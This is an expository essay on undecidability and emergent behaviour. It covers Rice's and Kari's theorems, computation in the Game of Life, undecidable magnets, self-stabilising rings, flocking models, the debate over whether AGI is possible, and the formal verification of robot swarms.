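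Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that if some programs have a property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. *Rice's Theorem* (Hadzilacos, 2024) gives examples, including whether a program accepts any input at all and whether it accepts only strings of odd length.

The proof shows that a checker for any such property would also solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program squares its input. To find out whether a program P stops on input x, write this new program:

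```
Q(n):  run P on x and ignore the result
       output n × n
```

If P stops on x, then Q squares every number it receives. If P runs forever, Q never outputs anything. The checker's verdict on Q would therefore reveal whether P stops, and Turing proved that no algorithm can always do that. For a different property, replace the second line with a program that has it. (If a program that never outputs anything already has the property, use one that lacks it.)

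The theorem does not apply to every question about programs. Anyone can count a program's lines, or find out whether it stops within a million steps by running it for a million steps. The theorem also concerns only methods that work for all programs. Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues noted in *More Really is Different* (2008) that it may still be possible to determine whether one specific machine squares its input.

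### A computer inside Life

These results apply to the Game of Life because people can build a computer out of its patterns. Stanford University (2001) explains how gliders can carry data, with a glider in the expected place standing for 1 and a gap standing for 0. A NOT gate, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, uses a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing gliders. The builder aims the gun across the incoming stream at a right angle, and two gliders that collide destroy each other. An incoming glider therefore removes one of the gun's gliders and leaves a gap in the output. If no glider comes in, the gun's glider carries on and the output is 1.

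A computer that can run every program also needs unlimited memory. In a proof published in 1982, Conway stored a number as the distance between a two-by-two block and the rest of the machine. Groups of gliders push the block away along a diagonal or pull it back, with no limit on the distance. Rendell (2014), in *Turing Machine Universality of the Game of Life*, built a universal Turing machine, which can run any program and keeps its data on a tape. Other parts of the pattern add blank tape at both ends faster than the machine can use it.

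Such a computer lets someone encode any program and input as a starting pattern that sends a glider out through a particular exit only if the program stops. No algorithm can determine for every program and input whether the program stops, so none can predict for every starting pattern whether that glider will appear. According to *Explaining Emergence* (2023), whether a pattern will eventually die out is also undecidable.

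Computing the next state of a repeating pattern that fills the Game of Life's grid is easy, but no algorithm can determine for every such pattern whether any state could have produced it one generation earlier. *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life* (Salo and Törmä, 2023) proves this. It also gives a pattern that repeats every 6,210 cells in one direction and every 37,800 in the other, and that has predecessors but no repeating ones. A search through repeating patterns would therefore never find a predecessor.

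### Kari's theorem on long-run behaviour

The undecidable questions above take a pattern as input and keep Conway's rule fixed. In 1994 Jarkko Kari proved a theorem about questions that take the rule as input. Every cellular automaton has a limit set, which contains the states of the whole grid that can still occur no matter how many generations have passed. In Life, a lone two-by-two block belongs to the limit set because it could have been there for any length of time. A state with no possible predecessor does not belong to it.

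Kari's theorem resembles Rice's. If some limit sets have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine for every rule whether its limit set has that property. For example, no algorithm can always tell whether a rule eventually drives every starting state to the same uniform grid.

Guillon and Richard (2010), in *Revisiting the Rice Theorem of Cellular Automata*, showed that the theorem holds with just one exception even for automata made of a single row of cells with two states each. The exception is that an algorithm can tell whether every possible row has a predecessor, in which case the limit set contains every row. In two or more dimensions, even that is undecidable.

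A limit set can include states that almost no starting pattern would lead to. Delacourt (2021), in *Rice's theorem for generic limit sets of cellular automata*, proved a similar result for a version of the limit set that excludes untypical behaviour. Every property that some of these sets have and others lack is still undecidable, so the undecidability does not depend on rare cases.

Loosemore doubts that Life's regular forms can be listed. Kari's theorem supports a similar doubt, but only about a method that covers all rules. It leaves open what people can prove about Conway's rule in particular.

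### Undecidable magnets

Gu and colleagues carried undecidability over to a standard model in physics. The Ising model represents a magnet as a grid of spins, each with the value 0 or 1, and gives every arrangement an energy:

```
H = Σ c(x,y) s(x) s(y) + Σ M(x) s(x)
```

Here s(x) is the spin at position x, c(x,y) is the strength of the interaction between the spins at neighbouring positions x and y, and M(x) is the effect of an outside magnetic field. Gu and colleagues studied the lowest-energy arrangement of spins on infinite grids made by repeating the same small block of interactions.

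They designed blocks of spins that perform calculations. When the field fixes the spins along a block's top edge, the lowest-energy arrangement has the result along the bottom edge. They tiled these blocks so that each layer of the grid represents one generation of a cellular automaton. The field on the top row sets the automaton's starting state, and the rest of the lowest-energy arrangement represents all its later generations.

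They then inserted large blocks whose spins are all 1 if a particular cell is live and all 0 if it is dead. With big enough blocks, the grid's magnetisation (the fraction of spins equal to 1) depends almost entirely on the fraction of the automaton's cells that are live, averaged over all time. That fraction is undecidable for automata that can run any program, so the magnetisation is too. Ignoring detail therefore does not always make a system predictable, even when the description is a single average over the whole system.

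Loosemore cited this result on the AGI mailing list in 2008 as support from other physicists for what he had been claiming. He added that he did not need a result this strong, since he claimed only that emergent properties can be practically impossible to work with.

The physicist John Barrow found the work interesting but pointed out that the grid is infinite, so its meaning for real, finite systems was unclear. Gu and colleagues accepted that finite systems are generally computable, but answered that scientists often understand finite systems through infinite ones. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) gives the standard example. Strictly speaking, only an infinite magnet can jump from one direction of magnetisation to the other. A finite magnet changes smoothly, but more steeply the larger it is, so the infinite model is a good guide to a large magnet.

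Their reply is only partly convincing, because the grids they built may not give such a guide. If a general method could calculate how large a finite grid must be for its magnetisation to come close to the infinite value, someone could compute that grid's magnetisation and answer the undecidable question. Therefore, no such method can exist. This limits what people can infer about an infinite system from finite samples, but it does not make the magnetisation of any finite magnet undecidable.

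The magnetisation of these grids is not a case of strong emergence either. Boschetti and Gray, in *Emergence and Computability*, suggested that what people call strong emergence may include processes that no algorithm can compute. But the interactions and the field still determine the magnetisation, even though people have no general way to work it out.

### A speed limit for spaceships

A spaceship in Life, such as the glider, is a pattern that reappears some distance away after a fixed number of generations. Conway proved in 1970 that no spaceship can cross empty space faster than half a cell per generation along a row or column, or a quarter of a cell per generation along a diagonal. *Spaceship Speed Limits in "B3" Life-Like Cellular Automata* (2009) gives a version of his proof that anyone can check by hand.

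Each cell's sum is its column number plus its row number, with rows counted downwards. If no live cell has a sum above 10 at generation 0, a cell with a sum of 12 has at most one live neighbour, so it cannot come alive at generation 1. The highest possible sum for a live cell at generation 1 is therefore 11.

Could a cell with a sum of 12, such as X = (6,6), be live at generation 2? The diagram shows X and the cells around its neighbour C:

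```
          column 4   column 5   column 6
row 4        .          a          a
row 5        a          C          V
row 6        a          U          X
```

To be live at generation 2, X needs exactly three live neighbours at generation 1, because it is dead at that point. Only C, U and V have sums of 11 or less, so all three must be live at generation 1. U and V have sums of 11, so they were dead at generation 0. For U to come alive, C and the two cells marked "a" in column 4 must all have been live at generation 0, since they are the only neighbours of U that could have been live. Likewise, V needs C and the two cells marked "a" in row 4. But then C had at least four live neighbours at generation 0, so it was dead at generation 1, and X cannot be live at generation 2. No cell with a higher sum can be live at generation 2 either, because it has at most one neighbour that could be live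 at generation 1.

The highest sum therefore rises by at most 1 every two generations. Moving one cell to the right raises a pattern's sums by 1, so each such move takes at least two generations on average. Moving one cell right and one cell down raises them by 2 and takes at least four. The grid is symmetrical, so the same limits hold in the other directions. The glider travels at exactly the diagonal limit, and another pattern, the lightweight spaceship, travels at the limit for rows and columns.

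A spaceship's speed is an emergent property, and Conway proved a limit on it. The limit also applies to patterns that nobody has discovered yet and to computers built in Life. There may be no way to know whether such a computer will ever stop, but a cell whose coordinates add up to 1,000 more than those of any live cell will stay dead for at least the next 1,998 generations.

The proof assumes that the starting pattern is finite and the space ahead is empty. An infinitely long line of live cells can move across the grid at one cell per generation. People have also built signal lines that reach this speed by filling the path with suitable patterns beforehand.

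### Coarse-graining the elementary automata

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that finding their state after a million steps takes about as much work as running them for a million steps. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, objected that this argument assumes people want every detail. They looked for simpler descriptions of the 256 elementary automata. Each is a row of black and white cells in which a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule sets the next colour for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules, numbered from 0 to 255.

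They grouped the cells of an automaton A into blocks of N and replaced each block with a single cell. They then looked for another automaton B that correctly describes how these new cells change. If P stands for the grouping, the condition is:

```
P(N steps of A) = one step of B, starting from P
```

The condition must hold exactly for every starting row. When it does, anyone who needs only the grouped information can run B and ignore A.

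Under rule 146, for example, a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The resulting patterns look random. But checking the possibilities shows that three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row, so every stretch of three or more black cells loses one cell at each end in every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in threes and counted a block as black only if all its cells were black. These blocks follow rule 128, under which black regions shrink.

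Rule 184 is a simple traffic model in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. The researchers grouped its cells in pairs, recorded only the number of cars in each pair, and obtained an exact automaton with three states. These correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour reversals. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected they could have found coarse-grainings for these too with more computing power.

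The successes include rule 110, which can run any program and therefore has undecidable long-run behaviour. However, Israeli and Goldenfeld accepted that one of its coarse-grainings is trivial. Rule 110 can never produce the sequence 01010, where 1 is black and 0 is white, so blocks with that sequence can appear only in the starting row. If these blocks are marked black and all others white, everything turns white after one step and stays white.

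Israeli and Goldenfeld found a better example in a 14-state automaton by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik that can also run any program. Its designers had left the rule unspecified in some cases, so Israeli and Goldenfeld had cells keep their state in those cases. By grouping the cells in pairs, they obtained a four-state automaton in which nothing ever changes. Three of the four states represent structures that persist forever in the original system, so anyone who finds one at the start knows it will still be there after a billion steps. Nobody has a general method for predicting the other activity around it.

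The magnetisation of Gu's grids is undecidable, but the survival of these structures is easy to predict, even though both properties are coarse descriptions of systems that can run any program. An engineer's ability to predict whether a system will meet its specification therefore depends heavily on which large-scale property the specification mentions.

### One method for all systems, or one proof for one system

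An undecidability theorem shows that no method gives the right answer for every system, but it is still possible to prove things about particular systems. Rice's theorem implies that no method can decide, for every program, whether it squares its input, yet a program whose only instruction is "output n × n" clearly does. Similarly, the fate of patterns in the Game of Life is undecidable in general, but people know what happens to the R-pentomino because they ran it until it settled down.

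Despite Kari's theorem, Gan, Li and Zhu (2026) likewise proved a new result about Life's limit set in *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared*. They constructed a finite pattern that can appear in a state in the limit set, as can a copy of it rotated by 90 degrees. No state in the limit set contains both the pattern and the rotated copy, however far apart they are.

The proof works backwards in time. If a state contains the pattern, any state that leads to it in two generations must contain the pattern in the same place. The pattern also fixes the values of a vertical strip of cells in earlier generations, and this strip grows by four rows at each end for every four generations further back. A rotated copy of the pattern fixes a horizontal strip in the same way. If both patterns were present and had a long enough history, the two strips would cross and require the same cell to be both live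 and dead. A computer checked two of the facts about small regions on which the argument depends, and the rest is ordinary mathematics.

Gu and colleagues, citing the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, pointed out that an undecidable question must have particular cases that nobody can settle from a given set of axioms. Otherwise an algorithm could decide the question by checking every possible proof in order until it found one that settled the case. In the halting problem, every such case is a program that runs forever, since anyone can prove that a program stops by running it until it does. So if someone asks for a guarantee about an arbitrary program, there may be no proof of it.

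Designers can avoid this problem by, for example, giving every loop in a program a fixed number of repetitions, so that the program always stops. This rules out some programs they might have wanted but leaves many useful ones. Rice's theorem did not prevent the seL4 team from verifying their kernel, because they needed a proof about only one program.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always gives a verdict on other people's programs and is always right, but it allows one that sometimes declines to answer. For example, a checker could approve a program only if it comes with a valid proof that it never deletes files. This checker would never approve a program that deletes files, but it would reject some that don't. If it rejected nearly everything, people would be tempted to bypass it.

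### Undecidable or merely expensive

Real computers have limited memory, so questions about them are decidable in principle, as are questions about Life on a finite board. A board of 15 by 15 cells has 2^225 possible states, or about 5.4 × 10^67, so it must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat the same cycle forever. Running it until a state repeats therefore shows everything it will ever do.

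Predicting what a finite system will do may take far too long to be useful. According to *Playing Games with Algorithms*, predicting whether a pattern dies out in a limited region is PSPACE-complete. Roughly, this makes it as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. *Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices* (2012) relates the undecidable properties of infinite magnets to NP-complete properties of finite grids. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case.

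An engineer may be unable to solve either an undecidable problem or one that takes too long to compute, but the two are different. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, whereas someone could still find a fast one for NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problems, because nobody has proved that these must take an enormous amount of time. The difference also matters when a system can grow, since a question that is decidable for each fixed size can be undecidable when a proof has to cover every size.

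Heavy computation is also usually a requirement of a general method or a complete search, and a well-chosen proof may avoid it. Conway's speed limit covers infinitely many patterns, but checking it involves only a few cells over two generations. Loosemore's modest claim, that emergent properties can be practically impossible to work with, is therefore true of some properties and false of others, even within the same system.

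### Landgrebe and Smith's case against AGI

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, concluded that complexity makes AGI impossible, whereas Loosemore thought only that a working AGI would have to be complex.

In their view, the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts how the brain behaves. But the brain is a complex system, and they argue that nobody can build such a model of any complex system. They say machines will never reach human-level intelligence, or even the general cognitive ability of a crow. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and argue that modelling complex systems in this way would require a bigger advance in mathematics than the invention of calculus.

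The computer scientist William Rapaport replied in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) that they had not proved this, and had shown at most that the task is impossible with current mathematics. They often write that no "existing" or "known" method works, which leaves room for a new one. He also noted that a textbook they cite on complex systems rejects the idea that such systems are incomprehensible and calls them "algorithmic".

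Rapaport's objection weakens the comparison with perpetual motion. A perpetual motion machine would violate the conservation of energy, but Landgrebe and Smith have no equally well-established law against modelling the brain. Their argument doesn't rest on a theorem like Turing's either. Even if it did, a proof that no single method can model every complex system would not show that nobody can model the brain.

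Rapaport also questioned whether AGI requires such a model. People drive cars and hold conversations without perfectly predicting what will happen, and a machine might do the same. He distinguished emulating a brain, which means reproducing its inner workings in detail, from simulating it, which requires only similar results. Many AI researchers want the results and do not mind how the machine gets them.

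This is the better objection, and AI's progress since the book came out supports it. Today's neural networks converse fluently, write software and prove theorems, although they do not emulate a human brain and their builders had no mathematical model that predicted their behaviour in detail. Landgrebe and Smith devoted a section of their book to why conversation machines are "doomed to fail", a forecast that has done very badly. They also treated mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI, so they cannot easily dismiss fluent conversation as a side issue.

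They could answer that fluency is not mastery, and that no machine yet matches people at everything. Their conclusion would then not be strictly refuted, but their premise that engineers must emulate the brain would still fail. The book is subtitled "Artificial Intelligence without Fear", and its reassurance rests on the claim that people cannot build what they cannot model. If people can build capable machines without being able to predict them, the difficulty of modelling complex systems is no longer reassuring.

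## Engineering group behaviour and proving it from local rules

Engineers often want emergent behaviour. If a group of simple robots can finish a job after losing a few members, no single robot is essential, and each can be cheap. But the engineers first have to find a rule for the individual robot that makes the whole group do the job. In *On Engineering and Emergence*, Fromm (2006) asked whether people can design "a predictable system with unpredictable properties" or whether the idea contradicts itself.

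He thought the conflict was real. Engineers normally give each part a fixed function, but a cell in the Game of Life can belong to a regularly flashing pattern for a long time, then never change again after a glider hits the pattern. An ant can be a soldier, an explorer or a nest builder, depending on the situation. The more freely a part can act, the less its designer can count on it to play a particular role.

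Fromm knew of no formal method for getting from a desired global behaviour to a local rule. He recommended the ordinary scientific method, in which the designer guesses a rule, predicts what it will do, simulates it and revises it. John von Neumann and Edgar Codd had designed cellular automata with self-copying patterns in roughly this way. Von Neumann's cells had 29 possible states, and he tested a few cases by hand. Codd needed only 8 states and used a computer to test each partial rule, backing up when one had undesirable effects. Fromm compared the method to the "graduate student algorithm", a joke from research on fractals in which a supervisor locks a student in a room with a computer until the student solves the problem. He admitted that the method depends on human creativity and may never find a solution.

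He was right that nobody has a general method for finding the rule, but too pessimistic in calling simulation the only major way to get from local rules to global behaviour. By then, researchers had already proved what some groups will do in every run, and a few of the proofs are short.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

The engineer Nancy Leveson studied emergence through accidents. According to the trade magazine Control, she warned that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed", because of how working components interact. NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander this way in 1999, with the legs, sensors and software all working as designed. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the jolt triggered the sensors that detect touchdown. The software was designed to switch off the engines after touchdown, so it switched them off while the craft was still high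 above the ground.

Leveson concluded that safety is an emergent property, which engineers cannot establish by making each component more reliable. Psych Safety's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* summarises one of her papers, in which she traces accidents to constraints that people or machines failed to enforce. She models an organisation as layers of control, from the regulator and the board down to the operator and the equipment. Each layer gives instructions to the one below and needs feedback from it. Control breaks down if the feedback is missing, or if someone's picture of the system no longer matches its state.

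A train must never move with a door open. The door controller checks that the train is stationary before it opens a door, and the motor controller checks that every door is shut before it starts the train. If both check at the same moment, both checks succeed and the train pulls away as the doors open, even though each controller seems safe on its own. The engineers have to constrain the interaction, for example by letting only one controller check and act at a time, because better doors and motors would not prevent the failure. "The train is stationary or the doors are shut" is then an invariant.

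Leveson (2011) developed these ideas in the book *Engineering a Safer World*. One chapter, *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, points out that hundreds or thousands of engineers may design a single system, so they need good specifications and communication to handle any emergent property. Her approach is a good way to find constraints that engineers would otherwise overlook, and it covers managers and regulators, whose behaviour no one can describe with a few exact rules. But engineers still have to show that their design enforces the constraints they identify.

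### Dijkstra's self-stabilising ring

A central computer can easily ensure that only one controller acts at a time by handing out turns. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wanted to know whether controllers could take turns without a central computer when each can see only its neighbours. He also wanted them to recover by themselves if a fault left them in a bad state. An invariant is not enough to guarantee recovery, because it has to hold at the start, and it may not hold after a fault.

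Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, called a system self-stabilising if it is certain to reach a legitimate state after a finite number of moves, whatever state it starts in. In his example, the machines form a ring, and a state is legitimate if exactly one machine has the "privilege", meaning permission to move. Each machine stores a number from 0 to K − 1 and follows one of two rules:

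```
machine 0:        if x[0] = x[last]  then  x[0] := x[0] + 1
other machines:   if x[i] ≠ x[i−1]   then  x[i] := x[i−1]
```

A machine has the privilege when its "if" condition is true. Machine 0's value returns to 0 after K − 1. When several machines have the privilege, any one of them may move next.

Take three machines with K = 3 and start them at 0, 2, 0. All three have the privilege, which is as bad as it can be:

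| Moves so far | Numbers | Machines with the privilege | Next to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 1 and 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 0 | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

After two moves only one privilege is left, and it then travels round the ring forever. Of the 27 possible starting states, 12 have more than one privilege, and all 12 reach a single privilege within two moves.

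The proof for longer rings begins by showing that the privilege can never disappear. If no machine other than machine 0 has it, each of them holds the same number as the machine before it, so all the numbers are equal and machine 0 has the privilege. The number of privileges also cannot increase, because a machine that moves loses its privilege and can affect only the next machine in the ring. Once there is a single privilege, it therefore passes from each machine to the next.

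Extra privileges eventually die out. Only machine 0 produces new numbers, and the others copy. In the ring of three, the other two machines hold at most two different numbers, so at least one of the three possible numbers is missing from them. Machine 0 always gets to move again, because without new numbers the others run out of differences to copy, so it eventually counts to a missing number. It then cannot move until the last machine holds this number too, and the number can get there only by passing through every machine in between. By then all the machines hold it, and only machine 0 has the privilege. The same argument works for a ring of any length if K is greater than the number of machines other than machine 0.

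One machine has to be different from the rest. In an earlier manuscript, *Self-stabilization in spite of distributed control* (1973), Dijkstra explained why identical machines can fail. Suppose a ring has four identical machines, and each starts in the same state as the one opposite. Whenever one machine moves, let the opposite machine move next. It has the same state and the same view of its neighbours, so it makes the same change, and the opposite pairs match again. The number of machines with the privilege is therefore even after every pair of moves, so the ring never settles on one.

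Dijkstra spent months unsure whether to look for a solution or for a proof that none existed. He heard that within weeks of his discovery someone was using the design to coordinate two computers. However, several machines may have the privilege while the ring is recovering, so a train that relied on the design could briefly move with its doors open. The proof also assumes that a fault changes only the stored numbers, not the rules.

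### Flocks that agree on a velocity

Dijkstra's machines have only a few states each, but mathematicians have also proved results about groups that move continuously through space. Cucker and Smale (2007), in *Emergent Behavior in Flocks*, studied birds that adjust their velocities to one another without a leader. At each time step of length h, bird i updates its velocity v and position x:

```
v_i(t+h) = v_i(t) + h Σ_j a_ij (v_j(t) − v_i(t))
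x_i(t+h) = x_i(t) + h v_i(t)

a_ij = H / (1 + |x_i − x_j|²)^β
```

Each bird adjusts its velocity towards the velocities of the others. The weight a_ij is the influence of bird j on bird i, H is the maximum influence, and the exponent β determines how quickly influence fades with distance. Cucker and Smale proved that if β is less than 1/2 and the time steps are short enough, the birds' velocities approach a common value and the distances between them approach constant values, whatever their starting positions and velocities. If β is 1/2 or more, their theorem guarantees this only for starting states that meet an explicit condition. Birds that start too far apart, or with velocities that differ too much, may scatter.

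Two birds on a line show where the limit comes from. Suppose they fly apart from the same point, with H = 1 and time steps short enough to treat the motion as continuous. For each unit of distance they gain, their relative speed falls by 2/(1 + d²)^β, where d is the distance between them. If β = 1, the total reduction never exceeds π, or about 3.14, however far the birds go. Birds that separate at a relative speed of 3 therefore settle about 14 units apart and fly at the same velocity. If they separate at a speed of 4, their relative speed never falls below about 0.86, so they keep moving apart.

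With β = 1/2, the reductions have no upper limit, so the birds always agree eventually, but they may be far apart by then. If they initially separate at a speed of 4, they settle less than 4 units apart, but at a speed of 20 they settle about 11,000 units apart. A guarantee that covers every starting state can therefore be of little use for some of them.

Ha and Liu (2009), in *A Simple Proof of the Cucker-Smale Flocking Dynamics and Mean-Field Limit*, used similar reasoning for whole flocks. They measured how spread out the positions are, X, and how much the velocities differ, V, and showed that

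```
|dX/dt| ≤ V          dV/dt ≤ −φ(X) V
```

Here φ(X) is a rate that depends on how strongly the birds influence one another at spread X. The flock cannot spread faster than its velocities differ, so V falls by at least φ(X) for every unit that X grows. If the possible reductions add up to more than the starting value of V, the spread has to stop growing. The proof does not involve tracking individual birds. It also covers β = 1/2 for any starting state, a result Ha had already shown with Eitan Tadmor, and it establishes faster convergence.

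Cucker and Smale acknowledged that the basic model is very idealised, because every bird influences every other at any distance. Their paper *The Mathematics of Emergence* (2006) extends the result to flocks in which some pairs do not influence each other directly, as long as chains of influence connect all the birds. *Robustness of Cucker-Smale flocking model* (2014) covers links that fail at random, and *Cucker-Smale model with finite speed of information propagation* (2021) gives conditions for flocking when birds receive information about each other after a delay.

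If an engineer used the model to control two drones and the product of the step length and the influence were 1, each drone would adopt the other's velocity at every step, so they would swap velocities forever and never agree. Even when the basic model guarantees that drones will eventually fly in the same direction at the same speed, it doesn't prevent them from colliding first.

### Specifying a robot swarm

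A robot swarm is a large group of simple, usually identical robots without a central controller. In *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, Winfield, Sa and colleagues (2005) argued that engineers will need proofs about swarms because few real applications can tolerate behaviour that might not emerge. They proposed to specify one robot exactly, combine many copies of that specification into one for the swarm, state the desired global behaviour, and try to prove that the swarm has it.

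They tried this on Julien Nembrini's alpha algorithm, which is meant to keep a swarm together using short-range radio. A robot normally drives forwards and counts the robots within range. If the count falls below a threshold α, the robot turns round. Once enough robots are back in range, it turns in a random direction so that the swarm does not bunch up. The robots don't need data on their own position or each other's.

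Winfield and colleagues wrote the desired behaviour in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. □ means "at every moment from now on" and ◇ means "now or at some later moment":

```
□◇ (every robot is in contact with another robot)
◇□ (every robot is in contact with at least k others)
```

The top line requires the robots to regain contact every time they lose it. The bottom line requires them to stay in contact permanently from some moment on. Neither guarantees that the swarm stays together. If k is 1, four robots can satisfy both by splitting into two pairs that drift far apart. The researchers pointed out this gap in the bottom line and noted that such splits can happen with the alpha algorithm.

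They also simplified the model considerably, using robots that moved in four directions on a square grid, did not avoid collisions and had α = 1. An initial study suggested that an automated prover could handle a fixed number of robots on a finite grid, though slowly. The main achievement was to state the properties precisely enough to be tested.

### What the model checker found

*Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) used model checking, which examines every reachable state, to test whether every robot that lost contact would always regain it. The robots moved on a small grid whose opposite edges were joined, so a robot leaving at the top came back at the bottom. Each could detect robots in the eight surrounding squares.

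They had to decide how to model the robots' timing, and the answer depended on their choice. They tried two robots on grids from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8, and three robots on grids of 5 × 5 and 6 × 6:

| Timing | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|
| One robot may take many steps before another moves | fails | fails |
| Each robot moves once per round, in any order | fails | fails |
| The robots take turns in a fixed order | fails | fails |
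| All the robots move together | holds | fails |

When a property fails, a model checker produces a run that violates it, which people can examine to look for the cause. Dixon and colleagues thought the upper three kinds of timing were unrealistic. In the first kind, one robot could take hundreds of steps while another stood still, but real robots move at about the same speed. They considered simultaneous movement the best match because the real robots, as a group, behave almost as if they moved in step.

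The failures with three robots were more serious. In one, on a 5 × 5 grid, robots 1 and 2 head north together while robot 3 heads south:

| Step | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) |
| 1 | (0,1) | (0,2) | (1,4), out of contact |
| 2 | (0,2) | (0,3) | (1,0), now heading north |
| 3 | (0,3) | (0,4) | (1,1) |

Robot 3 turns round, as the algorithm requires. But the other two are still in contact with each other, so the algorithm doesn't make them stop or turn. All three robots travel at the same speed, so robot 3 follows the others forever without catching up.

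Doubling the radio range did not solve the problem, and neither did requiring contact with two robots instead of one. The same behaviour appeared in a separate simulation. Nembrini had already described a flaw of this kind, but the model checker found the flaw automatically in every three-robot case the researchers tried. The result does not show how often a robot gets lost, because a property that must hold in every run fails if a single run violates it. The algorithm may still suit a user who can tolerate losing a robot occasionally.

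### State explosion and swarms of every size

Dixon and colleagues began with small grids and few robots because the number of states grows quickly as either increases, a problem known as state explosion. On a 5 × 5 grid, a robot can be in any of 25 squares, face any of 4 directions and be in one of 2 modes (driving normally or trying to regain contact), which makes 200 combinations. Two robots have up to 40,000 joint states, three have up to 8 million, and ten have up to about 10^23. When the robots moved simultaneously, checking took less than a second for two robots but could take more than an hour for three. The team stopped at these small cases because the failures already appeared to show a real flaw in the algorithm.

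Checking every swarm size one by one would never finish, and no general method can determine whether a swarm's local rules guarantee a property at every size. Suppose robots stand in a line, communicate with their neighbours and each store one square of a computer's tape. A line of n robots can run any program that needs at most n squares. The robots raise a flag if the program stops and freeze if they run out of squares. For any particular n, a model checker can determine whether the flag ever goes up. But the flag stays down for every n exactly when the program runs forever, and no algorithm can decide that for every program.

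Researchers therefore restrict how the robots may interact. Suppose identical robots share a narrow corridor, and a robot may enter only when it is empty. If two robots in a swarm of a thousand ended up in the corridor together, we could delete the other 998 from the run. Every move by the remaining two would still be legal, because removing robots cannot block the corridor. The same failure would then occur in a swarm of two, so checking two robots covers every larger swarm.

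This shortcut does not work for the alpha algorithm. Its robots react to the presence of neighbours, so deleting one robot may make another turn round when it would otherwise have driven on. As a result, a group of two robots can pass a test that a group of three fails.

Another way to reduce the number of states is to count robots instead of tracking each one. If the robots are identical, which robot is doing what often doesn't matter. Suppose each of 100 robots is resting, searching or carrying food home. Listing each robot's activity gives 3^100 possibilities, or about 5 × 10^47, but counting only the robots doing each activity gives 5,151. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, developed this kind of coarse-graining into a method for checking a property of swarms of any size on a single, potentially much smaller model.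 They tried it on the alpha algorithm.

The same two researchers have also studied behaviour that appears only when a swarm is large enough. They look for a threshold size and prove that every swarm above it has the property. This guarantee is particularly useful to engineers, who can then add robots without verifying the swarm again. However, it applies only to swarms that fit the method's restrictions. A robot's position is hard to include because counting works best when there are few possible states and many robots.

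### Sensors, rules and specifications

In the alpha model, a robot detects every other robot within a fixed distance and none beyond it. Real radio signals fade and bounce off walls. A robot that misses one message might turn round unnecessarily and lead its neighbours to do the same. The proof for two robots does not cover such cases.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, dealt with this problem by changing what they tried to prove. They did not try to show that nothing bad ever happens in the world. They aimed to show that the program making the decisions never chooses something it believes to be bad:

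```
□ ¬bad      becomes      □ B(¬bad)
```

The symbol ¬ means "not", and B means "the program believes that". The researchers ran the program through every combination of information it could receive, without assuming anything about which were likely. They could check one agent at a time and combine the results to prove properties of a group. Their examples included search-and-rescue robots, satellites and a car's cruise control.

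The resulting guarantee is "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects". A car could be proven never to pull out when it believes another car is alongside, and still hit one that its sensors missed. This is a much weaker guarantee than safety on the road, but it makes the assumptions about sensors explicit, so others can test them. Those assumptions can be hard to see in a detailed model of the road.

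The specification may be wrong even if the model is right. In *Challenges and Directions for Engineering Multi-agent Systems*, Winikoff (2012) discussed the common requirement that something "eventually" happens. For a parcel delivery company, this is too weak, because a delivery in a thousand years would satisfy it, but also too strong, because no system can deliver a parcel if the only bridge is closed. He quoted a remark comparing a system with emergent behaviour to the specification "surprise me", and he thought how to balance adaptability and predictability was still an open problem.

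Progress on specifications has been slow. *Towards a Formal Specification for Self-organized Shape Formation in Swarm Robotics* (2025) uses the specification language Z to describe robots that arrange themselves into a shape. Its authors knew of no earlier formal specification of that process. The paper provides an outline for designing such a swarm, much as Winfield and colleagues did for the alpha algorithm 20 years earlier.

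All these proofs also assume that no part's rule ever changes. If Dijkstra's machines could rewrite their rules, or the birds could learn to ignore one another, the theorems would no longer apply.

### Whether a proved property is still emergent

Cucker and Smale used "emergence" or "emergent" in the titles of both papers, though they proved that the behaviour follows from the birds' rule. The word fits if an emergent property is one that a whole has through the interaction of its parts and that no part has alone. Agreement on a velocity requires more than one bird, whether or not anyone has proved that the flock will reach it.

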